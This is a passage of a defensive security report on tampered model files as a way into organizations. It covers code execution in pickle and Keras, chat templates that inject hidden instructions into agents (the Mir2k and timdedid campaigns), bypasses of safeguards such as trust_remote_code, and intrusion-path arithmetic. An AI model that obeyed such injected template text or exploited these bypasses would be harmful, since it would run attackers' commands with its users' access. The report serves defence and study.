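# Model Files as a Way into Organizations: Evidence from Penetration Tests, Scans and Incidents

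## Background: shared models and intrusion tests

A trained machine-learning model is a set of files. Organizations download such files from public websites and run them on their own machines, much as programmers do with free software libraries. Some model formats can contain instructions that the computer runs while opening the file. A stranger who tampers with such a file can add instructions that run with the same access as the person or program opening it. Security specialists have warned for some years that an intruder could get into an organization this way, and a few have tried it in authorized tests.

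This report is about intrusions through model files. Whether an AI system can carry out a hack is a separate question. MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October release notes for a catalog of intrusion methods called ATT&CK, list an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among the new entries. In a case like that, the intruder uses AI as a tool, and the victim need not own a model.

Whether a downloaded model file can let an intruder into an organization is also a separate question from whether someone can talk a chatbot into misbehaving. The usual way to make a chatbot misbehave is prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into text that the model reads, and it can have serious results. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a sister catalog for attacks on AI systems, includes the case of MathGPT, a web application that used the language model GPT-3 to write Python code for math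 problems and then ran the code. A user typed requests that made the application print its server's settings, including the key to its GPT-3 account. The attack ran code on a real server, but nobody had tampered with a model file.

### What a model consists of on disk

Most of a model's size comes from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, often billions of them. The program that loads the weights also needs a description of the network (how many layers, of what size, in what order), which is usually in a small configuration file. A language model also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the network handles, and a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model takes as input. When a network's design is too new or unusual for the common loading libraries, its publisher may add Python files, called custom model code, that the library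 runs if the user allows it. A *model artifact* is any of these files.

The term is deliberately broad. MITRE counts chat templates, tokenizer metadata, configuration and processing logic among the parts that can make an artifact unsafe. The harm may occur when a user loads the file, when the software that runs the model starts up, or when someone sends the model a request. A defender who checks only the weights therefore misses several places where logic can sit. The parts can also be combined, as in GGUF, a format for language models that can store the weights and the chat template in a single file.

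The file format also matters. Saving a model turns the objects a program holds in memory into a file, and *deserialization* rebuilds them. Many models built with PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks, use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file can call functions while it loads. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the numbers and their descriptions, with no instructions to run. Other common formats, including ONNX, HDF5 and TensorFlow's own, differ in how much they can hold besides numbers.

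A tampered chat template is a borderline case. It belongs to the subject because it is distributed inside a model artifact, but it typically changes the text the model reads, which is closer to prompt injection than to a break-in. The attacker gains influence over the model's answers, and over any tools the model can operate, without necessarily gaining control of the machine.

### From a public hub into production

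Most organizations lack the data, specialists and computing time to train a capable model from scratch, or would rather not pay for them, and somebody else has usually published a model that nearly meets their needs. According to MITRE, organizations most commonly fine-tune such a model, which means they download it and continue training it on a smaller, private dataset. Others run the downloaded model unchanged.

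People find these models on a *model hub*, a public site where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. Hugging Face is the best known. Dark Reading's *ML Model Repositories* compares it with npm and PyPI, the public collections of ready-made packages for JavaScript and Python programmers. Attackers have been uploading malware to those collections for years. Hugging Face scans what people upload, but a model's popularity on the site is a poor guide to who published it. Mary Walker, a security engineer at Dropbox, described trending models "that some random person put there". Walker's colleague Adrian Wood registered an account in a well-known company's name, and engineers from the company then asked to join it.

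A model's route into production typically starts when a data scientist loads it into a notebook, an interactive document that combines text with code that can be run piece by piece. If the model looks promising, a training cluster fine-tunes it on company data. The fine-tuned model goes into a model registry, the organization's internal store of model versions, and from there to the servers that answer requests. The *ML environment* consists of the notebooks, training cluster, registry and servers.

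In a more automated organization, a pipeline, rather than a person, fetches the model, tests it and builds it into a container image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found 1,453 different models in more than 20,000 images they pulled from private registries that their owners had left exposed to the internet. About half of the models were in the ONNX format. MITRE includes this work as a case study.

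Several machines, each with its own permissions, may load the same artifact along such a route. Code hidden in the artifact could run on each one, unless an earlier step has saved only the weights to a new file.

### How an intrusion proceeds

Running code on one machine is only the beginning of an intrusion. *Initial access* is the step by which an intruder first gets into a target's systems, and the first machine or account under the intruder's control is the *foothold*. The intruder then checks what the machine can reach and collects credentials (passwords, access keys and tokens) stored in files, settings and memory. Credentials allow *lateral movement* from one compromised machine or account to others. MITRE notes that in an ML environment, an intruder may reach model registries, notebooks or training pipelines this way. The goal is usually *high-value data*, the data whose loss would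 hurt the organization most (testers often call it the crown jewels), and the last step is to copy it out.

Intruders can get stuck between any two of these steps. In early 2023 a team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency tested a federal agency with the agency's consent. The testers broke in through an unpatched web server and took over the entire group of Solaris machines around it, but they could not get any further (CISA, 2024). They lacked credentials for the Windows part of the network, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. The team was also running a phishing campaign (deceptive emails to staff), which gave them a foothold on the Windows side, where they found administrator credentials. They used these to reach full domain compromise, meaning control of the accounts and machines that the Windows network manages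 centrally, and nobody at the agency noticed for five months.

How far an intruder gets depends largely on which credentials are within reach of the first machine, and fairly little on how the intruder got in. The same would hold if the way in were a tampered model. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an assessment in which the testers got in almost by accident, through a web shell (a small remote-control script) that an earlier security assessment had left behind. They still went from the outer network to full control.

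### Penetration tests, red-team engagements and assumed breach

A *penetration test* is an authorized attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in an agreed set of systems. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) set out the method in a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The testers first agree on rules and goals with management, then gather information about the target and compare it with known vulnerabilities. Then they attack, writing up the results as they go. After a successful attack, they usually gather information again because they can now see more of the network. NIST calls penetration testing "an iterative process that leverages minimal access to gain greater access". The client may forbid particular tools or testing at particular hours, and the testers may stop before an action that would do damage.

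The European Central Bank's (ECB) *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a scheme for testing banks and other financial firms, notes that penetration tests often examine a single system in isolation. They do not reproduce a targeted attack on a whole organization, including its people and procedures. A *red-team engagement*, which is an authorized, goal-driven imitation of a real intruder, is meant to do that. It tests detection and response as well as prevention. Under the ECB's scheme, the testers work on live production systems and use scenarios based on intelligence about who might attack the firm. The security staff do not know about the test; only a small control team inside the firm does. The work is expensive enough that the ECB treats one test every three years as normal, whereas NIST suggests that a yearly penetration test may be enough.

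In an *assumed-breach test*, the client gives the testers a foothold instead of having them break in, and they measure what they can reach from it. The idea is old. NIST's guide describes insider scenarios in which testers start behind the firewall with, for example, an ordinary employee's access. Larger engagements also use the idea. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* guidance on red-team test plans (2025) requires the plan to state when and how the client will give testers a "leg-up" if they fail to reach a milestone.

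Two CISA engagements, whose results the agency published in August 2026, show why the difference matters to readers of test reports. At a water-sector organization, three employees clicked on the testers' malicious links. The security staff isolated the affected workstations after about 10, two and 20 minutes, which ended the break-in, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). CISA then switched to assumed breach. The organization's own IT staff ran the testers' program on a machine chosen for the purpose, and from there the team found an unprotected password for a service account with excessive permissions and took over the domain. At the other organization, a government-services body, the phishing worked and the alerts led to no effective response. It learned of the breach only when CISA told it afterward, according to Paganini's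 *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026).

The report records "full domain compromise" for both organizations, but only one result includes a break-in that succeeded against real defenders. Similarly, if a client agrees to run a tester's program on a data scientist's machine, the test can show how far an intruder would get from that machine, but not whether a tampered model would have reached it or gone unnoticed there.

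### MITRE ATLAS and its maturity labels

Much of the vocabulary above comes from MITRE, an American nonprofit that maintains both ATT&CK and ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI-enabled systems, and of ways to mitigate them. MITRE started it in 2020 and now updates it monthly. A *tactic* is a stage or aim of an attack, such as initial access, and a *technique* is a way of achieving it. Case studies describe whole attacks as sequences of techniques. ATLAS treats an intrusion through a model mostly as an ordinary intrusion. Of the 16 tactics in the July 2026 version, 14 have a direct counterpart in ATT&CK, and the other two cover getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

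MITRE adds a technique to ATT&CK only if somebody has observed it in real operations, which excludes techniques that are hypothetical or seen only in a lab. ATLAS is more permissive, so a technique may be listed there even if no criminal has used it. Since September 2025, each ATLAS technique has therefore carried a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a *feasible* technique as one that has worked in a research or academic setting, a *demonstrated* technique as one that has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system, and a *realized* technique as one that a threat actor has used in a real incident.

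| ATLAS technique | What it covers | Label, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | Getting in by way of a model from an outside source | Realized |
| Unsafe AI Artifacts | A victim loads or runs a harmful artifact | Realized |
| Embed Malware | Malicious code inside a model file | Realized |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Container Registry | Overwriting a stored container image, which may include a model | Demonstrated |
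| Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Tampering with chat templates and similar parts | Demonstrated |

The top three rows suggest that real attackers have used model files, but the labels are limited evidence for the claim at issue here. A technique needs only one incident to count as "realized", so the label doesn't indicate frequency. "Unsafe AI Artifacts" covers both files that only change a model's behavior and files that take over a machine. MITRE also labels each technique separately, whereas the claim concerns a chain from a tampered file to a foothold to high-value data. Every step could have been realized somewhere without anyone having completed the chain in one place.

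### What each kind of evidence can establish

Analysis of file formats can show that opening a certain kind of file runs code, and under which settings. Such findings are close to matters of fact, since anyone can read the format's specification and test them, but they don't show whether attackers use such files. Reasoning about attack paths can then be used to estimate what the code could reach once it is running, given what a notebook server or a training cluster normally has access to. These estimates depend on correct assumptions about normal access.

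Authorized engagements test that assumption in a real organization, with its actual permissions and sometimes with defenders who don't know about the test. There are few of them, and the people who publish them tend to choose the ones that worked. Researchers have also tested AI platforms on which many customers share the same machines. A successful attack there can show that one customer's model endangers another customer's data, but a company running a downloaded model on its own network is in a different situation.

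Only scans of public hubs provide data on large numbers of model files. They rely on *model scanners*, tools that inspect model artifacts for dangerous content without loading them. A scan can count the files that contain suspicious instructions, but it can't by itself distinguish an attack from a researcher's harmless demonstration. The count may also include malicious files that nobody has downloaded and that therefore haven't compromised any organization.

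Only incidents can show that criminals or spies use model files against organizations that never agreed to a test. Victims often keep quiet, so a short list of incidents is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. For each incident, it also matters whether the evidence shows that the intruder only planted a file, got a machine to run it, or reached the data.

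## Which model formats can run code when loaded

Whether opening a model file runs code depends on the file format, the program that opens the file and that program's settings. If code runs, it normally has the permissions of the process that loaded the model, so it has administrator rights only if that process does.

### Pickle

Pickle can save almost any Python object because a pickle file is a short program. Python includes a small interpreter that runs the file one instruction at a time. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the interpreter keeps a stack, a pile of values that instructions add to and take from. Most instructions add a simple value, such as a number or a piece of text. One kind finds a function by its name and adds it to the stack. Another takes a function and its inputs off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. The value on top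 when the program stops is the loaded object.

Calling functions has a legitimate use. Weights are stored in tensors, which are grids of numbers, and a programmer may prefer to keep a large tensor in a separate file. The saved object then only has to contain the name of that file and the name of a function that can read it. During loading, the interpreter calls the function, which reads the file and returns the tensor.

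This mechanism isn't limited to functions that rebuild objects. Python's official *pickle* documentation gives a harmless example. The data contain the name of a standard function that passes commands to the operating system, along with a command that displays "hello world". The interpreter finds the function and calls it with the command, so the words appear while the data are still loading. The user doesn't have to do anything with the loaded object. An attacker would use the same mechanism with a different function or command.

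Pickle stores a function's name but not its code, so the machine that loads the file must already have the module that defines the function. This hardly limits an attacker, since every ordinary Python installation includes functions that run commands and read files. The documentation warns, "Only unpickle data you trust." According to Kellas and colleagues, people have publicized the danger since 2011.

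A loading program can refuse to call anything outside a short list of approved functions. PyTorch has done this by default since version 2.6, so opening a malicious pickle in PyTorch no longer always runs its code. However, some legitimate models need functions outside the list, and the maintainers of some libraries turn the restriction off so that these models load. Someone who uses such a library, or an old version of PyTorch, may have no protection without knowing it.

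Pickle is also still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories (a repository is the collection of files published for one model), all with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% contained a pickle file, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models came only as pickle. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors files had 1.7 billion downloads a month, and those with only pickle had more than 400 million. The pickle-only figure is more useful here because anyone who loads a model from one of those repositories has to open a pickle, whereas a download from a mixed repository doesn't show which file the user opened.

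### Keras Lambda layers and other formats

Keras is a library for building neural networks out of layers, each of which transforms the data and passes the result to the next. A *Lambda layer* applies a Python function that the developer writes. For example, if an image model needs brightness values between 0 and 1 but the images use values from 0 to 255, the developer can add a Lambda layer that divides its input by 255. When the developer saves the model, Keras puts the function's compiled code in the file. When somebody else loads the model, Keras rebuilds the function from that code and makes it part of the network.

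The function in a Keras Lambda layer could also read a file or contact a server. The model contains the attacker's code itself, whereas a pickle contains only the names of functions already on the machine. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notices about software flaws, warns in *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) that the code may run with the same permissions as the application that loads the model.

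Keras has had a safeguard called safe mode since version 2.13. It is on by default and stops loading with an error if a model in the current .keras format contains a Lambda layer. The check did not cover models in the older SavedModel and H5 formats. For H5 files, Keras silently ignored the safe mode setting, according to OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv*, an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. The safeguard has had gaps in the current format too. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* reports that in Keras 3.14.0, certain operations outside normal loading, such as cloning a model, skipped the check because the code treated an unset safe mode as switched off.

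Google, which develops TensorFlow, told the CERT Coordination Center that it did not regard the Lambda problem as a vulnerability because the documentation already covered it. TensorFlow's security page warns that "models are practically programs that TensorFlow executes". The center published its notice anyway, to give users information they could act on. It argued that many newcomers assume that a trusted library will run only its own code and that a model will only compute predictions. Although the two sides disagree about who is responsible for preventing harm, both accept that loading an untrusted model can run untrusted code.

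There is less evidence about other formats. Kellas and colleagues list TorchScript, another PyTorch format, among those that permit executable content during loading. They say TensorFlow's SavedModel and ONNX allow operations that an attacker could abuse in specific settings, but they knew of no real attacks that used them. On present evidence, ONNX is therefore a considerably lower risk than pickle, though it can hold more than plain numbers.

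### Custom model code and the setting that permits it

Custom model code is the most open of these routes, because it consists of ordinary Python files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) uses DeepSeek-R1, a well-known language model from China, as an example. The model's repository includes a Python file that extends the standard configuration of transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models. Many publishers legitimately need such files, so a hub can't simply ban them.

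The safeguard is a setting called trust_remote_code, which is off by default. If a repository needs custom code and the user hasn't turned the setting on, the library is supposed to stop. In diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, the error message names the file, links to it and suggests that the user inspect it. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reproduces this message. PyTorch Hub, a separate service for downloading PyTorch models, has a similar setting called trust_repo.

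Once the user agrees, the code runs during loading with all of that user's permissions, and nothing restricts it to defining a network. The agreement also usually covers whatever the repository contains when the model is downloaded. A user who has read the code and found it harmless can still receive different code on the next download, unless they pin the revision by naming the exact version they want.

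This route does not depend on the format of the weights. A repository may store its weights in safetensors and still need custom code to build the network that uses them.

### Chat templates

The chat template, written in a language called Jinja, runs before every reply. It joins the messages of a conversation into a single text, with markers showing where each one begins and ends. A GGUF file stores the template in its metadata. Models in safetensors or PyTorch formats usually have it in a separate text file.

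A tampered template can add sentences that the user never typed and never sees. For example, it could add an instruction to begin every answer with a particular greeting, which the user would probably take for a quirk of the model. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two malicious uses of this method. In the Mir2k campaign, the added text made the model suggest a harmful command for the user to run. In the timdedid campaign, it contained hidden instructions for an agent, a model that can operate tools.

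Neither use requires the template to run code on the host, the machine running the model. The programs Düzgün discusses are written in C++ and process the template in a restricted engine that doesn't use Python, so the usual tricks for breaking out of a template don't work there. Software written in Python has to confine the template by other means, and its safety depends on how well it does so.

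The harm a template can do therefore depends on how the model's output is used. If the model only chats, the attacker can mislead the user, who may not follow the advice. If the model is an agent with access to a command line, the added text may lead it to run a command with the agent's permissions. That would give the attacker a foothold, but only if the model follows the hidden text and the agent has enough access. Somebody may also have to approve the command. Düzgün notes that Fogel and colleagues (2026) tested template attacks on 18 models and four programs for running them, including attacks that took over an agent's use of tools.

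### GGUF and the bytes after the last tensor

GGUF is a popular format for running language models on personal computers. According to the format description on Mintlify, a GGUF file starts with a header that gives the format version and the number of tensors. The header also contains the metadata, a list of named values that includes the chat template. The rest of the file consists of a table with an entry for each tensor, padding to align the data, and the tensor values, in that order.

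The table determines how much of the file a program reads. llama.cpp is a widely used program for running these models. The copy of its GGUF reader on Searchfox, a site for browsing source code, calculates each tensor's size from its table entry, adds up the sizes, and reads that many bytes of tensor data. If the table lists tensors of 640 and 320 bytes, the reader takes 960 bytes and stops. It doesn't check whether the file continues, so a further 500 bytes after that wouldn't change how the model loads or behaves, and the user would get no warning.

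Someone can therefore hide a program at the end of a GGUF file. Loading the model doesn't run the program, because the software that loads the file never reads those bytes. Something else has to read them from the disk and start the program, which the command in Mir2k's templates was meant to do. Finding a hidden program in a GGUF file is evidence that someone intended it to run, but doesn't show that it ran on anyone's machine.

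A GGUF file that contains no code could still do damage if the program reading it had a bug. For example, a malformed file might contain sizes that cause the program to write outside its allocated memory. The llama.cpp reader has several checks for impossible sizes. Such an attack depends on a bug in a particular version of a program, which an update can fix, whereas pickle's ability to call functions is part of the format.

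### Safetensors

Hugging Face created safetensors so that people could share weights in a file that can't run code. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a safetensors file has a header of at most 100 megabytes, which describes the tensors, followed by the raw numbers. The format is now the default for sharing models on Hugging Face's hub.

The format also requires the tensors listed in the header to account for every byte of the data section. This rule is meant to prevent *polyglot* files, according to the documentation on Docs.rs. A polyglot is valid in two formats at once, so one program might read it as weights and another as something else. A safetensors file with a program added at the end breaks the rule. According to Düzgün, the standard loader refuses any file whose tensors don't fill it exactly.

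The loader did not always do this. Two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the library in March 2023 (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*). They found that anyone could append data to a file without making it invalid, and warned that two programs could then read the same file as two different models. They reported ten problems and rated none high severity. They also praised the library's handling of memory, the area where bugs in file readers are often most dangerous. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the review allowed Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI to move toward making the format their default.

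One of the ten problems was that the tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could itself run malicious code. Converting a pickle usually requires loading it, which runs any code it contains on the machine doing the conversion, even if the resulting safetensors file is harmless.

Safetensors also protects only the weights file. It places no restrictions on the custom model code, configuration and chat template stored alongside it. Many repositories also keep the old pickle file for older software, so a rule that allows only safetensors models closes the pickle route only if the organization's software actually loads the safetensors file. The organization still needs separate rules for the other files in the repository.

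### Flaws in the safeguard in 2026

A model's configuration file contains only settings, but a flaw in the transformers library allowed it to cause code to run. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2026-4372. The library could download add-on packages called kernels, which make certain calculations faster. A setting in the configuration file could make the library download a kernel from an untrusted repository and run the Python code inside. This could happen even if the weights were in safetensors and the user had left trust_remote_code off.

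Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* lists versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x as affected, on machines that also have the optional kernels package. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-4372*, lists every version before 5.3.0. The narrower range is probably more accurate because the code responsible did not exist before 4.56.0, but upgrading from an older version is still advisable. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, released on March 4, 2026. Transformers no longer accepts the setting from a model's configuration, and it asks the user's permission before running kernels from outside an official collection.

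Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the roughly six months before the fix. That figure greatly overstates the number of exposed machines, because the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period and automated systems often download the same software repeatedly. Pluto's researchers exploited the flaw in their own demonstration, but we can't tell from that whether any criminal used it.

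The slow spread of the fix is a more serious concern. Hugging Face released it ten days after the researchers' report but mentioned it only in passing in the release notes, and the CVE record did not appear until May 24, 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. A second flaw in transformers became public on June 3. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), it affects version 5.2.0 when someone loads a LightGlue model (a type that matches points between images), because the model's configuration could override the user's refusal to run custom code.

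In July, Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran described three CVEs in diffusers, all caused by the same design mistake. The library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another, so the loading step could run files that the check had not covered. To exploit CVE-2026-45804, an attacker had to change the repository between the two steps, an interval of about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests. The attack also worked only if the user didn't already have the files. The other two vulnerabilities did not depend on timing.

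Version 0.38.0 of diffusers fixes all three flaws by moving the check to the point where the code loads. The public records list this version as the fix: OSV's *PYSEC-2026-41* (2026) for CVE-2026-44827, GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) for the flaw with that number, and GCVE's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) for CVE-2026-44513. Zaban and Shani date the release to April 30, while Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) gives May 1. Either way, users had almost three months to upgrade before the detailed account appeared.

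| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with the kernels package | 5.3.0 | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | 8.8 |

Zaban and Shani also reported a related problem in transformers, which Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged. If a user had agreed to run a repository's custom code, the library could in some cases fetch a newer version of that code than the one it had started with. It displayed a warning but still ran the new code.

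A year earlier, in April 2025, researchers disclosed a comparable flaw in PyTorch that let a malicious file run code even when the user had asked to load only weights. Pluto Security concludes that defenders should treat loading a model as running code, whatever the settings. That is a sensible rule for designing systems, but it overstates the risk. An up-to-date library with the safeguard on will stop ordinary custom code, so an attacker needs an unpatched flaw on that machine.

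### What can run, by format

The table below covers only what could run if someone loaded the file. We can't determine from the format alone whether anyone loads a malicious file, or what data and credentials the machine that loads it can access.

| Part of the model artifact | What can run | When | With whose permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Any function available to Python, unless the loader restricts the choice | During loading | The loading process |
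| Keras model with a Lambda layer | A function stored in the model, if safe mode is off, missing or skipped | During loading or use | The loading process |
| TorchScript | Executable content that the format permits | During loading | The loading process |
| TensorFlow SavedModel, ONNX | Operations that an attacker could abuse in some settings | During loading or use | The process running the model |
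| Custom model code | Any Python code, if the user allows it or a flaw bypasses the setting | During loading | The loading process |
| Configuration file | Nothing by itself, but it can lead a flawed library to run other code | During loading | The loading process |
| Chat template | Template logic that changes the text the model reads | Before each reply | Normally none on the host, though an agent may act with its own |
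| GGUF weights | Nothing, and readers ignore extra bytes at the end | – | – |
| Safetensors weights | Nothing, and the loader refuses a file with extra bytes | – | – |

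## Why a loaded model may start close to sensitive data

The main argument for taking model files seriously as a way in is that malicious code in a model may start close to sensitive data. How much an intruder gains depends on what the process that loads the model can access. In an ML environment, this may include the training data, credentials for the company's storage and the model registry. An intruder who enters through an office laptop usually needs several more steps to get to valuable data.

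### The route from an office laptop

The route from an office computer to sensitive systems can be long, as a 2022 CISA test shows. A large critical infrastructure organization asked the testers to reach two sensitive business systems. The testers sent tailored emails to seven employees, and two ran the testers' program (CISA, 2023). From one of those employees' workstations, the team looked up who administered a SharePoint server, which holds shared documents, and gained another foothold by emailing those people. From there, the team reached the SharePoint server, obtained the credentials of the domain controller (the server that manages a Windows network's accounts), and then reached the servers that install software at every site. Finally, the team took control of three workstations next to the sensitive systems.

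The organization never noticed the team, but a request for a one-time passcode blocked their login to one system, and the test ended before they could try their plan for the other.

The office route isn't always this long. An analysis by the security vendor XM Cyber, reported by eSecurity Planet in 2022, found that 63% of critical assets were one step from the point of breach and 94% were within four. XM Cyber sells software that maps such paths, and an intruder may fail even on a short one.

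### What is within reach in an ML environment

Training a model on company data requires access to that data. According to *Permissions*, part of Amazon Web Services' guidance on building machine-learning platforms, a notebook needs a role (a set of permissions) that lets it access data in S3, Amazon's storage service, and start training jobs. Any code that runs in the notebook can use the same role.

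ML environments often hold credentials for other systems too. *Becoming the trainer*, by Brett Hawkins, describes attacks that IBM's testers have carried out for clients. Notebooks can contain passwords in plain text, and the settings on training machines frequently include credentials for the company's large data stores. But Hawkins's scenarios begin with phishing or stolen credentials, so they are evidence of what an intruder finds inside an ML environment, not of whether a downloaded model would get the intruder there.

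An intruder with write access to the model registry could also replace a model that other machines load. In ITSPmagazine's 2024 interview *Confused Learning*, Adrian Wood of Dropbox says that such access is typical, because a training job has to save its result somewhere.

Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* describes an extreme case. The quick setup for SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, used to create a role that could read and write files in every S3 storage area in the customer's account. Aqua's researchers built a test model containing a Python file that SageMaker runs when it loads the model. The file ran even with trust_remote_code turned off, because that setting controls only the transformers library. The code then altered scripts belonging to another Amazon service in the same account, without a stolen password.

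### Adrian Wood's reasons for choosing these environments

Wood, who has used tampered models in authorized tests, listed eight reasons for targeting ML environments on the blog 5stars217 in August 2023:

1. The environment often has access to sensitive data.
2. The intruder arrives in or next to the crown jewels, and reading data there looks normal.
3. Neither the model hub nor the target is likely to notice.
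4. Defenders have fewer tools for models than for ordinary software packages.
5. Few attackers had tried the method.
6. ML environments exist to run code.
7. Large files and complicated formats are hard to analyze.
8. Being close to the data makes the theft quick.

Reasons 1, 2 and 8 are essentially the same point about location. Reason 5 has become weaker since 2023 because the method is now widely known.

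Normal access to sensitive data can also make an attack harder to detect. If a payroll clerk's laptop copied two million customer records, security staff would have good reason to investigate, but a training job may read that many every night. *You sound … confused*, the slides for Wood's talk at the DEF CON hacker conference, adds that ML engineers have to work with restricted data and that the heavy use of containers complicates detection. An investigator who looked into an alert from one of Wood's tests suggested that it was probably model training. However, it isn't normal for a training job to send data to an unfamiliar server outside the company.

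### The arithmetic of a shorter path

An intruder who has to complete several steps in a row fails if any one of them fails. *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (2026), a study that uses a design for water treatment plants as its example, therefore multiplies the chances of the steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P is the chance of reaching the data, and each p is the chance of completing one step after completing the earlier ones.

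The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose the office route has five steps: getting a program onto a laptop, stealing credentials, moving to a server, getting into the data store and copying the data out. If each step has a 0.6 chance of success, the whole route has a chance of 0.6⁵, or about 0.08.

For the model route, let q be the chance that someone at the target loads the tampered model in the ML environment and its code runs. The code then has to use the environment's access to read the data and copy it out. If each of these two steps also has a 0.6 chance of success, the whole route has a chance of q × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36q. The model route is more likely to succeed than the office route only if q is more than about 0.22.

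The threshold of 0.22 is 0.6³, the chance of completing the three extra steps on the office route. It rises quickly as moving around the organization gets easier. If each step has a 0.9 chance of success, the model route is better only when q exceeds 0.73, compared with about 0.03 if the chance per step is 0.3. A model file therefore gives an intruder the largest advantage against organizations with good ordinary internal defenses.

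An intruder can also try both routes. The same study calculates the chance that at least one of several separate paths succeeds as one minus the chance that all of them fail. If q is only 0.1, the model route succeeds about 4% of the time, but adding it raises the intruder's overall chance of success from about 8% to 11%. So defenders may have reason to close the model route even if it isn't the most likely way in.

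### Removing credentials or adding a boundary

Standing credentials stay usable whether or not a job needs them. If the company removes them from the ML environment, the intruder must take an extra step to get access another way. If that step succeeds with probability 0.6, the model route's chance of success falls to about 0.22q.

A network boundary lowers the chance that an attack step crossing it will succeed. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) calculates the chance of a step by multiplying the chance of exploiting the target by the chance that the network lets the intruder reach it. If a boundary around the ML environment blocks most outgoing connections, so that the intruder's code can reach an outside server only 30% of the time, the chance of copying the data out drops from 60% to 18%.

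| ML environment | Chance of getting the data | Model route is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Standing credentials, open network | 0.36q | 0.22 |
| No standing credentials | 0.22q | 0.36 |
| Boundary on outgoing connections | 0.11q | 0.72 |
| Both changes | 0.06q | Never |

The office route stays at 0.08 in the table. A control on the data store itself, such as requiring a passcode, could make both routes harder.

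After Aqua's report, Amazon narrowed SageMaker's default role, which removed some standing access. It also emailed affected customers that they had to narrow their existing roles themselves. Many companies could probably remove more access without disrupting work, since Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) reports that 73% of SageMaker roles were inactive.

### Steps that depend on each other

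The example gives every step the same chance of success, whatever happened earlier, but real steps are not independent. In CISA's 2023 test of a federal agency, a former employee had left a password file on an open network share. CISA reports that the file contained passwords for several privileged accounts, one with administrator rights over the parent domain. After finding it, the testers had a much better chance of success at every later step. *FASHION* (2019), a paper on designing networks to limit attacks, notes that researchers often assume independence anyway because the calculation is much harder without it.

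The assumption makes long routes look worse than they are. If an intruder has a 0.9 chance of success at each step in half of all organizations, which are careless, and a 0.3 chance in the other half, which are strict, the average is still 0.6. But the five-step route succeeds about 30% of the time overall instead of 8%, almost entirely at the careless organizations. Two steps succeed 45% of the time instead of 36%. An intruder who can't tell the two groups apart would then prefer the model route only if q were above 0.66, about three times the original threshold.

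### Build servers and developer laptops

Build servers, which turn source code into finished software, also hold powerful credentials, so ML environments aren't unique in this respect. Elastic points out that an intruder who controls one automated build job may get cloud credentials, software signing keys and deployment keys all at once. NSA and CISA's *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023) describes such systems as attractive targets. In March 2026, attackers compromised the security scanner Trivy, affecting more than 10,000 build workflows, according to Security Boulevard (2026).

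Developers' laptops can be just as useful to an intruder. In May 2026 an attacker used a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code to take over a GitHub employee's device. The attacker then copied about 3,800 of the company's internal repositories, Sophos reports. VentureBeat quotes GitHub's assessment that the theft involved only internal repositories.

The objection defeats any claim that models are a uniquely good way in, but not the narrower claim that they can be a better way in than an ordinary office laptop. A build server or developer's laptop typically leads to source code and the means to alter software, whereas an ML environment leads to training data, which may include customer records. A data scientist's laptop can lead to both. A software company may therefore reasonably worry more about its build servers, while a hospital that trains models on patient records may worry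 more about its notebooks.

### Well-separated ML environments

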